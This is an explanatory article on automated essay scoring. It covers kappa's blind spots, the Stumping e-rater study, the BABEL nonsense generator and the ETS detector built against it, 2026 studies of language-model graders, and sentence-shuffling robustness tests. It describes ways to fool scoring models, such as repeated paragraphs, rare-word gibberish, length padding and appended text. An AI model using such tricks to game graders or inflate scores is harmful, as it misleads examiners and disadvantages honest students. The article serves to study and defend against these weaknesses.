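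| Expected penalties | 72.0 | 74.6 |
| Kappa | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Five points is the largest possible gap on this scale, so each nonsense essay adds the maximum penalty of 1. The new essays also widen the spread of scores, which slightly raises the expected penalties. Kappa becomes 1 − 21.0/74.6, or 0.72.

The program fails on every nonsense essay in the batch, yet its kappa still equals the kappa between the two human raters on the competition's letters about computers. The drop of 0.06 is noticeable, but about a hundred more one-point errors on ordinary essays would lower the kappa just as much, so nobody could tell from it that the program rewards nonsense.

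One nonsense essay in every 200 is also a high rate. With five in 100,000, kappa would fall by less than 0.001. If the test set contains none, kappa can't be used to predict how the program would score them, so someone has to write some to find out.

### The invitation to fool e-rater

For *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), 27 people accepted an invitation from ETS to write essays for the GRE, the admissions test for graduate schools. They included students, linguistics professors and specialists in writing assessment. The researchers explained how e-rater worked and which cue words it looked for, then asked each person to write some essays that it would score too high and others that it would score too low.

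Two trained readers scored the 63 essays without knowing what each writer had intended. Their scores correlated with each other at .82, but e-rater's scores correlated with theirs at only .42 and .37. The two readers' scores were within a point of each other on 92% of the essays, while e-rater's were within a point of a reader's on about 65%.

Writers found it easier to raise e-rater's score than to lower it. Of the 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 did, 20 of them by at least a full point above the readers' average. Only 10 of the 24 essays meant to score too low did. The most successful trick was repeating the same paragraphs several times. Faulty logic and rambling also worked, as long as the essay used relevant words and complex sentences.

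According to NCTE's summary of the study, e-rater gave a 6 to some essays that people marked very low. These essays used key phrases from the question but simply agreed with the argument they were supposed to analyze. A grader can easily detect repeated phrases by comparing strings of words, but it needs to track what the writer is claiming to detect that an essay endorses an argument instead of examining it.

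Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might not score essays accurately if a high-stakes test used it alone. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that later versions flag repetitive essays and send them straight to human raters. That countered the most successful trick, but it didn't improve the program's own reading of the essays.

### BABEL

In *BABEL Generator*, Perelman writes that defenders of automated scoring replied that expert writers could fool the programs but students could not. He decided to test this with another computer program, which would be less intelligent than any student. In 2014, he and three undergraduates from MIT and Harvard built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, meeting weekly for four weeks. They based it largely on the features that Attali and Burstein had published.

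A user types one to three keywords, and BABEL produces an essay full of long, rare words in more or less grammatical sentences. One essay includes the question, "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?"

Perelman paid to submit BABEL's essays to ETS's practice website for the GRE, where e-rater scored them from 1 to 6. He lists the scores and lengths of 38 essays:

| E-rater score | Number of essays | Length in words |
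|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 896 to 998 |
| 5 | 18 | 558 to 998 |
| 4 | 4 | 481 to 536 |
| 3 or lower | 0 | |

The average score was 5.3. Another essay, at 1,071 words, was too long for the program to score. Perelman made each longer essay by generating two from the same keywords and mixing their paragraphs at random, as he explains in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020). The random order evidently didn't keep these essays from scoring well, and the extra length may have helped. The website's comments on top-scoring essays praised their "clear and insightful position on the issue".

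These were practice tests, and Perelman didn't vary length while holding everything else constant, so we can't tell from the table exactly how much length contributed. Whatever the effect of length, a competent reader would give these essays the lowest possible mark. So e-rater didn't understand this kind of essay even in the weakest sense, although it agreed closely with human raters on ordinary ones.

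Not every automated grader would necessarily make the same mistake. Perelman reports high scores from three other programs, but BABEL's designers targeted published features such as word length and rarity. A language model that scores from a rubric doesn't have to add up those features, so e-rater's scores are a poor guide to how such a model would score the same essays.

### The detector and what it detects

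ETS responded by building a detector. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated over 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 questions from five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 and flagged none. A 2016 version with a new coherence feature gave somewhat lower scores on some tasks, but Cahill and colleagues acknowledged that the scores were still much higher than the essays deserved.

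They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to separate BABEL's essays from students' essays. It was a "random forest", a large collection of decision trees that vote on each essay, and its inputs were the same feature values that e-rater uses for scoring. It correctly classified all 41,260 essays in a test set kept out of its training data, 21,851 of which came from BABEL.

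The features that had earned BABEL's essays high scores also made them detectable. BABEL's words were so rare that its values on e-rater's vocabulary measure didn't overlap with the students' values. Unusually rare words raise the score in e-rater's weighted average, but the classifier can learn that real students never use words that rare.

A detector could still harm honest students by flagging their essays, so Cahill and colleagues ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests. It flagged fewer than 100, and human raters had given nearly all of those the lowest mark or judged them impossible to score. In a high-stakes test, a flagged essay goes to another person, and e-rater's score doesn't count.

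Perelman answered that the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist, since no student could run BABEL during an exam. He had built BABEL to show that e-rater's score doesn't depend on meaning, and the detector doesn't change the scoring. From ETS's published results, he estimated that the newer e-rater still gave a 5 to about three-quarters of the BABEL essays on one task. He compared a proxy to a home library. A wall of books usually belongs to a well-read person, but an interior decorator can buy books by the foot. On this analogy, recognizing one decorator's taste still doesn't show whether the owner has read anything.

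Cahill and colleagues agree that a student is unlikely to produce such text in an exam, but they conclude that BABEL is therefore an extreme case with little bearing on normal use. In high-stakes tests, if e-rater's score is far from the human one, ETS typically discards it and sends the essay to another person. On this view, a grader for student essays needs to work on the essays students write, and the detector is there to catch text like BABEL's.

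This is a good defense of using e-rater alongside people, but it doesn't show that e-rater understands the essays it scores correctly. The same features produce the score whether a student has used a rare word well or BABEL has used it at random, and BABEL's success shows that an essay can have high values on those features without being meaningful. BABEL doesn't show that e-rater's scores for ordinary students are usually wrong, because in ordinary essays the proxies and the qualities they stand for mostly do occur together.

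The defense is weaker for students who are neither entirely sincere nor writing gibberish. Perelman points to essays from mainland China, which e-rater scored on average more than half a point higher than human raters did on one GRE task. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools might be part of the reason, because students could memorize large chunks of polished text and reproduce them in the exam. A human rater might notice that the text didn't quite fit the question, while e-rater would score it highly for grammar and structure. Such essays would be much harder to filter out than BABEL's, because each sentence makes sense and a real student could have written it.

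Cahill and colleagues recognized that BABEL's essays were easy to detect and that essays mixing some nonsense with reasonable text would be harder to catch. For a more general approach, they measured how closely an essay's words are related in meaning. They represented each word as a vector and averaged the similarity of every pair of content words. BABEL's essays had lower averages than students' essays on all five tasks. The overlap was small on four tasks but considerable on the fifth, which asked students to compare two sources.

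This measure would help catch an essay whose words are unrelated. But the average over all pairs doesn't change when the words are reordered, so it can't capture what the essay claims. A letter that contradicts itself about computers and families could still get a high cohesion score because its words are closely related throughout.

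## How closely do current language models score like people?

Researchers have had to measure language models' agreement with people afresh, and most of their results date from 2024 or later.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies published between January 2022 and August 2025. Kappa, a measure of agreement between the models and human raters, ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Most studies reported values above 0.30, but many fell short of 0.70, the level ETS researchers prefer for automated scoring. Within one study, kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the instructions and the essays.

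Agreement with human scores tended to be higher for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, when the model was given a detailed rubric and sample essays, and on public essay collections than on ordinary classroom work. Li and colleagues didn't average the figures or test what caused the differences, because the studies varied in too many ways at once and some reported only their best result.

### Results from 2026

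In March 2026, Mathew and colleagues published results for three GPT and three Llama models on the prize competition's letters about computers, its stories about patience, and 1,917 essays by university students learning English. The best kappa on any of the three sets was 0.34. Newer models weren't consistently better. Llama 4 agreed with people less than Llama 3 did on the competition essays but more on the learners' essays.

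Llama 3.1, a close relative of Llama 3, did twice as well on another collection. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, April 2026) reported a kappa of 0.60 for the model on ASAP 2.0, a newer set of argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. The two models are so similar that the essays and the instructions probably explain most of the difference.

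Language models have matched human graders less well on school-leaving exams. In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026) tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 101 Austrian exams. At best, 32.8% of the final grades matched the human ones. Austria has five grades, so guessing at random would match 20%.

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 used much newer models. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 of the ASAP 2.0 essays, and four Anthropic models score the first 50 of those. The table shows the best kappa in each study.

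| Study | Published | Essays | Best performer | Kappa with human scores | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathew and colleagues | March 2026 | 1,783 letters about computers | Llama 3 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Mathew and colleagues | March 2026 | 1,917 learners' essays | Llama 4 | 0.34 | no figure |
| Kubesch and colleagues | March 2026 | 101 Austrian exams | Llama 3.3 | 0.48 | no figure |
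| Kucia and colleagues | April 2026 | 24,728 ASAP 2.0 essays | Llama 3.1 | 0.60 | 0.745 |
| Corsi and colleagues | October 2026 | Cambridge assignments | Best model or combination | 0.62 | no figure |
| Corsi and colleagues | October 2026 | Nottingham assignments | Best model or combination | 0.42 | no figure |
| Corsi and colleagues | October 2026 | Manchester Metropolitan assignments | Best model or combination | 0.35 | no figure |
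| Rangel and Davalos | November 2026 | 1,000 ASAP 2.0 essays | GLM-5.2 | 0.60 | 0.745 |
| Rangel and Davalos | November 2026 | 50 of those essays | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.75 | 0.745 |

The last row is the best evidence that a recent model can match people's scores about as closely as people match each other's, without training on scored essays. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.73, almost level with Fable. But with only 50 essays, the 95% confidence interval for Fable is wide, from 0.59 to 0.85, and overlaps those of the best open-weight models on the same essays. The study has no figures for the strongest models from OpenAI or Google. In the university results, the same three models did far better at Cambridge than at Manchester Metropolitan, so results from one collection may not hold for others.

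### Severity

One reason for a low kappa is severity, a rater's tendency to score the same work lower than others do. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured severity in August 2026, following a plan fixed before data collection. Twelve models each scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on its 0-to-1,000 scale. On average, Llama 3.3 scored 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below them. Yet all twelve models' scores correlated similarly with the human marks, at between .47 and .56.

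Trained people differ much less in severity than the models do. On four of the prize competition's questions, the two human raters' averages were about 1% of the scale apart, while the most and least severe models were 15% to 33% apart.

Correlation ignores how severe a scorer is, as it did with Page's judges, while kappa combines severity with every other kind of disagreement. If a program scored each of the ten invented essays from the explanation of kappa one point too low, its correlation would be 1 but its kappa would be only 0.71. Similarly, Llama 3's scores for the letters about computers had a correlation of 0.57 with the first rater's but a kappa of only 0.30.

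Sunkavalli compared two versions of Claude Sonnet on the same Brazilian essays. Version 4.6 scored them 133 points lower than version 4.5 did. Its average kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.25, while its correlation with the human marks rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53. A change in severity explains the drop in kappa much better than a decline in the model's ability to follow essays, which we might have inferred from kappa alone.

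Whether scores come out too high or too low depends on the model and the task. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT and Gemini models with pairs of human graders on trial exams from Estonia. On a 27-point scale, GPT-4.1 scored ninth-graders' essays 1.7 points too high on average and twelfth-graders' essays 4.7 points too high. A prompt that asked for stricter marking barely changed the twelfth-grade figure.

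A tester can use a sample of human-scored essays to estimate how much higher or lower a model scores than people on average, then subtract that difference. With 100 such essays, Sunkavalli reduced the models' typical error on the ENEM scale from 191 points to 160. Most of the disagreement was therefore about particular essays rather than how harshly the models scored overall. Some of it must be noise in the human marks, which came from practice websites that published one set of marks per essay and no information about the graders.

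### Too many scores in the middle

Models also tend to avoid the ends of the scale. In Rangel and Davalos's main test, 97% of the models' scores were a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that people scored 1. According to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026), two versions of ChatGPT showed a similar pattern on 50 undergraduate bioscience essays, and one of their marks differed from the human mark by 40 points out of 100. Corsi and colleagues found the pattern in all three of their models. Averaging the models' marks didn't remove it, because the models erred in the same direction.

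Part of this pattern comes from random error in the human scores. An essay that got a 6 is more likely than most to have had a generous rater, so a second competent rater would give such essays less than a 6 on average. For the same reason, that rater would give essays that got a 1 a higher score on average. Even a perfect grader would therefore seem to avoid extreme scores.

Sunkavalli tested for this by grouping competition essays by the first rater's score, then comparing the models' scores with those of the second rater, whose errors should be unrelated to the first's. The models still bunched their scores on two of the four questions, including the letters about computers. The effect disappeared on another question and reversed on the remaining one, which asked for a long narrative.

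We can make a rougher check on the ASAP 2.0 essays. If the human kappa of 0.745 is close to the reliability of one person's score, a grader with no random error would have a spread about 0.86 (√0.745) times a human rater's. The median model's spread was only 0.62 times a human rater's, so noise in the human scores explains some of the difference, but not all of it.

### Following the essay but weighing it differently

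Like Diederich's readers, a model may understand an essay but weigh its qualities differently from other graders. Marking each quality separately can help show whether this has happened.

Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI grade your essays?*, asked 37 German teachers to rate 20 stories by pupils in years 7 and 8 on ten criteria. Three to seven teachers rated each story. The best of the five models was OpenAI's o1-preview. Its overall ratings had a rank correlation of .74 with the teachers' averages, so it put the stories in a similar order. With so few stories, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly .45 to .89.

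| Criterion | Rank correlation between o1 and teachers |
|---|---|
| Spelling and punctuation | .81 |
| Direct speech and inner monologue | .81 |
| Conclusion | .71 |
| Headline | .70 |
| Expression and sentence structure | .68 |
| Plot logic | .61 |
| Main part | .47 |
| Introduction | .13 |

Seßler and colleagues conclude that the models are better at judging language than content. The two weakest results, for the introduction and the main part, support this view, since both criteria cover whether the story builds suspense. But o1 did reasonably well on the conclusion, which has to bring the strands of the story together. For plot logic, o1 ranked the stories moderately well but gave them an average of 5.19 out of 6, while the teachers gave 3.93. It may have failed to detect breaks in the logic, or it may have detected them but scored leniently because the writers were 13.

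Spelling is the clearest sign that the model and the teachers had different priorities. The model could recognize poor spelling about as well as the teachers could, but its spelling marks correlated at .89 with its overall marks, compared with .61 for the teachers.

Kucia and colleagues tested models on essays by English learners, each scored from 1 to 5 on six traits, and got their worst results on grammar. Llama 3.1's kappa was 0.57 for cohesion but only 0.20 for grammar, where its marks were about a point too low on average. The researchers suggest that people forgive mistakes that don't obscure the meaning. Mathew and colleagues also found that models were harsher on mistakes than people were. Every essay with the highest possible human score contained errors that a grammar checker flagged, and the models often marked such essays down and pointed out the mistakes. The models also gave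 short, undeveloped essays more credit than people did, often noting that the student had at least addressed the question.

In these cases, the models had evidently detected real features of the text, so the low kappa isn't good evidence that they failed to process it. But a model could notice misspelled words and recognize the topic without following any of the essay's argument.

### How much people disagree

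Human markers don't always agree with each other either. Corsi and colleagues had no second set of marks for their assignments, so they used older studies of British universities for comparison. A 1997 study of psychology degrees found correlations of .47 to .93 between first and second markers on compulsory courses. A 1990 study of examination answers found correlations of .47 to .72. The best model's rank correlation at Cambridge, .67, falls within both ranges. At the other two universities, the figures were near or below the bottom of these ranges.

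Estonia's final-year essay exam gives a sense of how often human graders disagree widely. Two people grade each essay, and a third steps in if their scores differ by more than 30%. That happened with 5.5% of 7,220 essays in 2023 and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024. Of the 96 students who appealed in 2024, 60% got a higher score.

In the Estonian trial exams, Karjus and colleagues checked how often a model's total fell within the human range. For ninth-graders, GPT-4o's total did so on 67% of essays and o4-mini's on 68%. For twelfth-graders, Gemini 2.0 Flash's did so on 55% and GPT-4.1's on only 36%. The test is easier than it sounds because the range runs from the sum of the lower marks on nine criteria to the sum of the higher ones. If two graders differ by a point on six criteria but reach the same total, the range is still six points wide.

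A language model can agree almost perfectly with human raters where they agree almost perfectly with each other. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, a June 2026 study of school assessments, found a kappa of 0.951 for GPT-5 on mathematics answers. Human raters' scores on the Massachusetts state tests correlate at .95 to .97. The low kappas for essays therefore don't reflect a general inability to apply a scoring guide, but they could reflect vaguer criteria, greater difficulty in following an argument, or both.

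Models may also be prone to halo, in which a judge's general impression of an essay influences every trait score. Page suspected this weakness in human judges. In the German study, GPT-3.5's marks for the nine specific criteria all correlated with its overall mark at .86 or more. The teachers' correlations ranged from .61 to .90, and o1's from .38 to .95.

High correlations alone don't prove halo, because good writers tend to be good at several things. Sunkavalli therefore estimated what each mark should be, given the quality of the essay, the difficulty of the criterion and the severity of the rater, and looked for correlations in the differences between the actual and estimated marks. On the stories about patience, these correlations were .07 to .36 for the models, and .36 and .47 for the two human raters. On a second set of stories, they were .27 to .58 for the models, and .53 and .59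 for the human raters. So there was no sign that the models had more halo than trained raters. The planned comparison had suggested that they did, but it compared the models' marks on Brazilian essays with people's marks on American ones, and Sunkavalli considers the question open. Asking for each mark in a separate request cut the models' halo by about half.

### Matching the scores by another route

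Agreement can also rise for reasons unrelated to understanding the essay. Corsi and colleagues tested 27 prompts for each model on a sample of assignments and kept the one with the smallest error. For Claude and Gemini, the chosen prompt contained no rubric but stated how common each grade was. Being told that few students get very low marks helps a grader avoid large errors, even without reading the assignment.

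Length is an even better shortcut. In the ASAP 2.0 essays, human scores had a rank correlation of .73 with the number of words. For the median model in Rangel and Davalos's study, it was only .42. Kucia and colleagues found a similar difference and took it as a sign that their model stuck more closely to the rubric's content criteria. That may be partly right, but longer essays also tend to be better developed, which the rubric rewards. When Rangel and Davalos controlled for length, their models' scores still correlated with the human ones, so the models weren't scoring length alone.

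Rangel and Davalos then used 100 human-scored essays to learn how to convert a word count into a score. Length alone reached a kappa of 0.688 on the remaining essays, higher than any of the 18 open-weight models had managed on its own. Combining length with the average score from the three best models raised it to 0.758, slightly above the human figure. In one run, the formula was:

$$s = -6.91 + 0.57\,m + 1.39\,\ln(\text{words})$$

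Here $m$ is the three models' average score. An essay starts with 1 point and gets another for each of the cut-offs 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03 that $s$ passes. Suppose all three models give an essay a 3. If it has 200 words, $s$ is 2.16 and the final score is 2. With 300 words, the final score is 3, and with 610 words it is 4.

Rangel and Davalos's figures suggest that these models don't order essays as well as people do, although the paper concludes that calibration, rather than capacity, limits their scoring. If the models only used the scale differently, new cut-offs should have been enough to fix the problem. But with new cut-offs and no word count, the three models' average reached only 0.621. Most of the improvement came from adding word count.

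The combined grader agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but students could easily inflate their scores. Stretching an essay from 300 to 610 words would add almost a full point to $s$, even if the new half contradicted the essay's thesis. The three models' average would have to fall by about 1.7 points to cancel the gain.

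## What do controlled edits show that a grader responds to?

We'd expect high agreement with human raters both from a grader that understands essays and from one that has only learned which measurable features go with which scores. To tell them apart, we need a test on which we'd expect the two graders to behave differently. Controlled edits, such as reordering an essay's sentences, are one way to build such a test.

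The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favors one hypothesis over another. Here, it is the probability of the result if the grader follows the essay, divided by its probability if the grader only predicts the score. Multiplying our earlier odds that the grader follows the essay by this ratio gives our new odds.

Suppose we initially consider the two hypotheses equally likely. The table uses invented probabilities for two tests. One measures kappa on ordinary essays. The other shuffles each essay's sentences and checks whether the average score falls by at least half a point.

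| Result | Probability if the grader follows the essay | Probability if it only predicts the score | Likelihood ratio | New probability that it follows the essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa is high | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.14 | 53% |
| Score falls after shuffling | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8.00 | 89% |
| Score doesn't fall after shuffling | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 18% |

The high kappa barely changes our opinion, while either result of the shuffle changes it a lot, though not enough to settle the question. A grader could follow the essay but give little weight to its order, which is why the table has 0.20 instead of zero. A grader that only predicts scores could have learned that good essays rarely open with "In conclusion", which is why the table also has 0.10.

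### Eight edits to the same essays

*Beyond Agreement* (Wang, Hu and Zhao, 2024) tried eight edits on two sets of essays. Each edit was meant to raise or lower the score for accuracy, complex language or good organization, which the researchers chose because the rubrics of four English tests and a research collection called ELLIPSE all reward them. Simple programs added errors and shuffled sentences. GPT-4 Turbo corrected errors, then rewrote the corrected essays in fancier or plainer language.

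The effect of an edit is the average change in score:

$$\Delta S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(S(t') - S(t)\bigr)$$

Here $S(t)$ is the grader's score for essay $t$, $S(t')$ is its score for the edited version, and $n$ is the number of essays. If the scores of three essays go from 3 to 2.5, from 4 to 4 and from 3.5 to 3, the effect is −0.33.

One set had 1,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007, which human raters had sorted into low, medium and high. The other had 2,568 ELLIPSE essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12, with human scores from 1 to 5. The graders included three encoder models trained on scored essays, and GPT and Llama models that received a rubric.

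The table shows the effects on the TOEFL essays for DeBERTa, the encoder model with the highest kappa, and for GPT-4 Turbo prompted without sample essays. Both graders' scores are on a five-point scale. DeBERTa gives each essay a probability of being low, medium or high. To get a score, the researchers counted these categories as 1, 3 and 5 and took the average weighted by probability.

| Edit | Expected change | DeBERTa | GPT-4 |
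|---|---|---|---|
| Correct spelling, punctuation and grammar | Up | +0.99 | +0.92 |
| Misspell 30% of the words in half the sentences | Down | −0.92 | −0.80 |
| Add subject–verb agreement errors to half the sentences | Down | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Swap 30% of the words in half the sentences | Down | −1.24 | −0.80 |
| Use fancier words and sentences | Up | +0.33 | +0.66 |
| Use plainer words and sentences | Down | −0.27 | −0.24 |
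| Shuffle the sentences within each paragraph | Down | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Shuffle the sentences across the whole essay | Down | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| *Kappa with human scores on unedited essays* | | *0.741* | *0.380* |

The first six edits provide little evidence about our two hypotheses because they change things a program can count. Even the scores from e-rater, which nobody claims understands essays, would change with spelling errors and rare words. Shuffling is more informative because it leaves every sentence intact but can put a reason before the claim it supports, or a reply before the objection it answers.

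DeBERTa's scores matched human scores far better than GPT-4's did, but shuffling the whole essay lowered GPT-4's scores by nearly five times as many points. DeBERTa did respond strongly to swapped words within sentences, so it wasn't ignoring word order. It seems to have learned what a good sentence looks like without learning much about how sentences build on one another. This may be a result of its training, because if students who write good sentences usually also put them in a sensible order, a model can predict the score from the sentences without considering their order.

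Agreement can improve without a loss of sensitivity to order. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the language models' low agreement to strict scoring. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on just 100 scored essays raised its kappa on the TOEFL set from 0.408 to 0.592, and they report that fine-tuned models responded to the edits much as before.

### Reasons to doubt that GPT-4 followed the argument

GPT-4 took off 0.29 when an essay's sentences were shuffled, less than the 0.80 it took off for misspellings. We can't compare the two edits directly, since nobody knows how many misspellings are as bad as a shuffled argument. Still, many of the shuffled essays must have kept most of their score.

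Shuffling also lowered the GPT models' scores less on the ELLIPSE essays than on the TOEFL essays. One likely reason is that the ELLIPSE essays, written by younger writers, were less well organized to begin with, so there was less organization to disrupt.

Fancier wording raised GPT-4's scores by 0.66 points. In one ELLIPSE essay, a student hopes to "open my own personal store" and sell branded shoes. In the fancier version, the student hopes to "inaugurate my own boutique", and the shop is an "emporium". The rubric rewards a range of vocabulary, so a higher score isn't necessarily a mistake, but the student's plan is no better thought out. GPT-4 also wrote the fancier versions, so it might have scored them higher because they were in its own style. That can't be the whole explanation, because the larger Llama 3 model raised its scores by 1.19 points for the fancier wording, almost twice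 as much as for correcting all the errors.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4's comments reflected the edits. This time they showed GPT-4 sample essays with scores, then had it comment on the original and edited versions of 25 ELLIPSE essays for each edit. Three graduate students in linguistics compared each pair of comments without seeing the essays. For a misspelled essay, for example, they judged which set of comments pointed out spelling errors more clearly or more often.

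| Edit | Pairs in which the majority identified the edited essay |
|---|---|
| Fancier language | 100% |
| Swapped words | 80% |
| Corrected errors | 72% |
| Misspellings | 68% |
| Agreement errors | 48% |
| Sentences shuffled within paragraphs | 40% |
| Plainer language | 32% |
| Sentences shuffled across the whole essay | 20% |

For the whole-essay shuffle, the students identified the edited version in 5 of 25 pairs, chose the wrong one in 2 and reached no verdict in 18. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 criticized the organization of nearly every essay, edited or not, which would hide the difference. If so, a comment such as "transitions between ideas are abrupt" is poor evidence that the model found a particular break in the argument, since it might have made the same comment about the original.

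Wang and colleagues left out edits to content, such as replacing a good reason with a bad one or moving the essay off its topic, because changing what an essay claims also changes its language. A grader that lowers its score when sentences are shuffled could be responding to broken links between neighboring sentences rather than to the claims, because random order leaves pronouns with nothing to refer to and puts "secondly" before "first". An essay can reverse its position and still read smoothly from one sentence to the next, so a separate test is needed to show whether a grader notices the reversal.

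### How people score a shuffled essay

Wang and colleagues did not have human raters score the edited essays. They used the rubrics to determine which direction each edit should move the score, but the rubrics don't specify how far. If competent raters would take off 0.3 points for a shuffled essay, GPT-4's deduction was about right. If they would take off 1.5, GPT-4 and DeBERTa both deducted far too little, and the difference between the two models matters much less.

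An earlier study, *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020), offers a rough baseline. The researchers devised 15 ways to spoil an answer from the prize competition, including inserting song lyrics, deleting the ending and replacing the whole answer with BABEL's nonsense. They asked 200 people to score answers spoiled in eight of these ways. One group saw the original answer's score, while the other scored both versions.

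| Edit | People who lowered the score | People who raised it | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical errors | 91.3% | 6.2% | 39.5% |
| Random sentences deleted | 87.2% | 11.3% | 38.2% |
| Song lyrics inserted | 91.8% | 3.2% | 32.8% |
| True but irrelevant facts inserted | 88.6% | 8.6% | 29.2% |
| Sentences shuffled | 68.6% | 14.5% | 24.2% |
| False statements inserted | 79.9% | 10.6% | 23.9% |
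| Sentences repeated | 71.6% | 13.6% | 15.6% |

Nearly a third of people didn't lower the score of a shuffled answer. A single shuffled essay is weak evidence about a grader, because a competent reader might not lower its score either. Kabra and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that human annotators always gave the edited version a lower score, but their table contradicts this.

An average drop of 24.2% would take about 0.7 points off an essay scored 3. GPT-4's loss of 0.29 points is about 10% of that score, and DeBERTa's loss of 0.06 is 2%. On this comparison, GPT-4 responded to order less than half as strongly as people did, and DeBERTa hardly responded at all. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different essays, the people weren't trained raters working under exam conditions, and they knew they were judging an altered text. Kabra and colleagues also chose edits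 for the survey that automated graders had handled badly.

People took off more points for irrelevant true statements than for false ones. Kabra and colleagues had expected the opposite. Without human scores for comparison, a tester with the same expectation could have faulted an automated grader for scoring essays the way people do.

### One design, two results

Kabra and colleagues ran their edits on five automated graders that predate prompted language models. When they damaged grammar, replaced words with synonyms or shuffled sentences, three of the graders scored more than half of the edited answers higher than the originals. The best performer, an older kind of neural network called an LSTM that processes a text one word at a time, lowered the scores of 89% of the edited answers.

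Farag, Yannakoudakis and Briscoe (2018), in *Neural Automated Essay Scoring and Coherence Modeling for Adversarially Crafted Input*, had tested the same LSTM design and got nearly the opposite result. They took high-scoring essays from the prize competition and made ten random reorderings of each. The grader scored the original above a reordered version only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. Its kappa on normal essays was 0.739.

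The two studies differ in several ways that could matter. Kabra and colleagues' 89% combines shuffling with two other kinds of damage, and Farag and colleagues used only high-scoring essays. Oddly, the LSTM also lowered the scores of about 91% of answers with added text and about 91% of answers with deleted text, almost the same share as for the other edits. It might have detected every kind of damage, or it might have lowered the score of nearly any altered text, including one with harmless changes.

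A second kind of edit can distinguish these explanations. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025), a study of language models as reviewers of scientific papers, separates directional tests, where a score should move a certain way, from invariance tests, where it should not change. An essay grader should lower the score if the reasons are out of order, but not if the student's dog is called Max instead of Rex. In that study, damaging a paper's soundness lowered its overall rating by 0.07 on a ten-point scale and left its soundness score unchanged to two decimal places. A reviewer whose scores change this little would pass many invariance tests simply because it responds to so few edits.

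The tester must also make sure that an edit does what it is supposed to do. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) had a language model damage English-test answers on one criterion at a time, such as grammar or cohesion. Two trained graders separately compared each of the 104 damaged answers with its original, and both named the intended criterion every time. Huang and colleagues point out that this shows people could recognize the intended damage, but doesn't show that everything else stayed the same. For instance, grammatical errors can also make a text less cohesive, so a lower score might have more than one cause.

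Farag and colleagues then trained a grader to respond to sentence order. They built a second network that processed three neighboring sentences at a time and learned to tell original sequences from shuffled ones. On its own, this network ranked the original above its shuffled version 95% of the time. They next trained it jointly with the LSTM, and the combined system gave a zero to any essay whose predicted score was much higher than its coherence score.

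| System | Kappa on ordinary essays | Original ranked above its shuffled version |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM alone | 0.739 | 43% |
| LSTM trained jointly with the coherence network | 0.724 | 77% |

This shows directly that we can't tell from kappa whether a grader uses the order of sentences. The two systems' kappas are almost the same, and the system less sensitive to order has the slightly higher one. The essays contained enough information to learn about order, but the LSTM could predict the scores without it. The coherence network doesn't follow arguments either, because it never compares a thesis in the first paragraph with a reason in the fourth.

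### More recent tests

Wang and colleagues tested language models that are now several generations old, so their results are weak evidence of how current ones would respond. One later study used DeBERTa again, and another used a system built on GPT-5 models. Neither repeated the sentence shuffle on a prompted language model.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring* (2025), Ravindran and Choi of ETS trained DeBERTa on 15,528 argumentative essays by students in grades 6 to 12. It reached a kappa of 0.87 on other essays from the same collection, well above what Wang and colleagues got from DeBERTa on either of their sets. Ravindran and Choi then changed the essays in several ways and recorded how much the score changed on average, on a scale from 1 to 6.

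| Edit | Average change |
|---|---|
| Put all the words in random order | −2.10 |
| Reorder the passages between line breaks | −0.06 |
| Append ten words typical of high-scoring essays | −0.09 |
| Append a paragraph of impressive-sounding nonsense | −0.05 |
| Repeat the whole essay once | +0.93 |
| Repeat the whole essay twice | +1.28 |

The passages between line breaks may be whole paragraphs, so this reordering is milder than shuffling every sentence. But the pattern matches Wang and colleagues' results for DeBERTa, whose scores depended heavily on word order and hardly at all on the order of larger pieces. Although this grader had a higher kappa, it still wasn't sensitive to the order of the argument.

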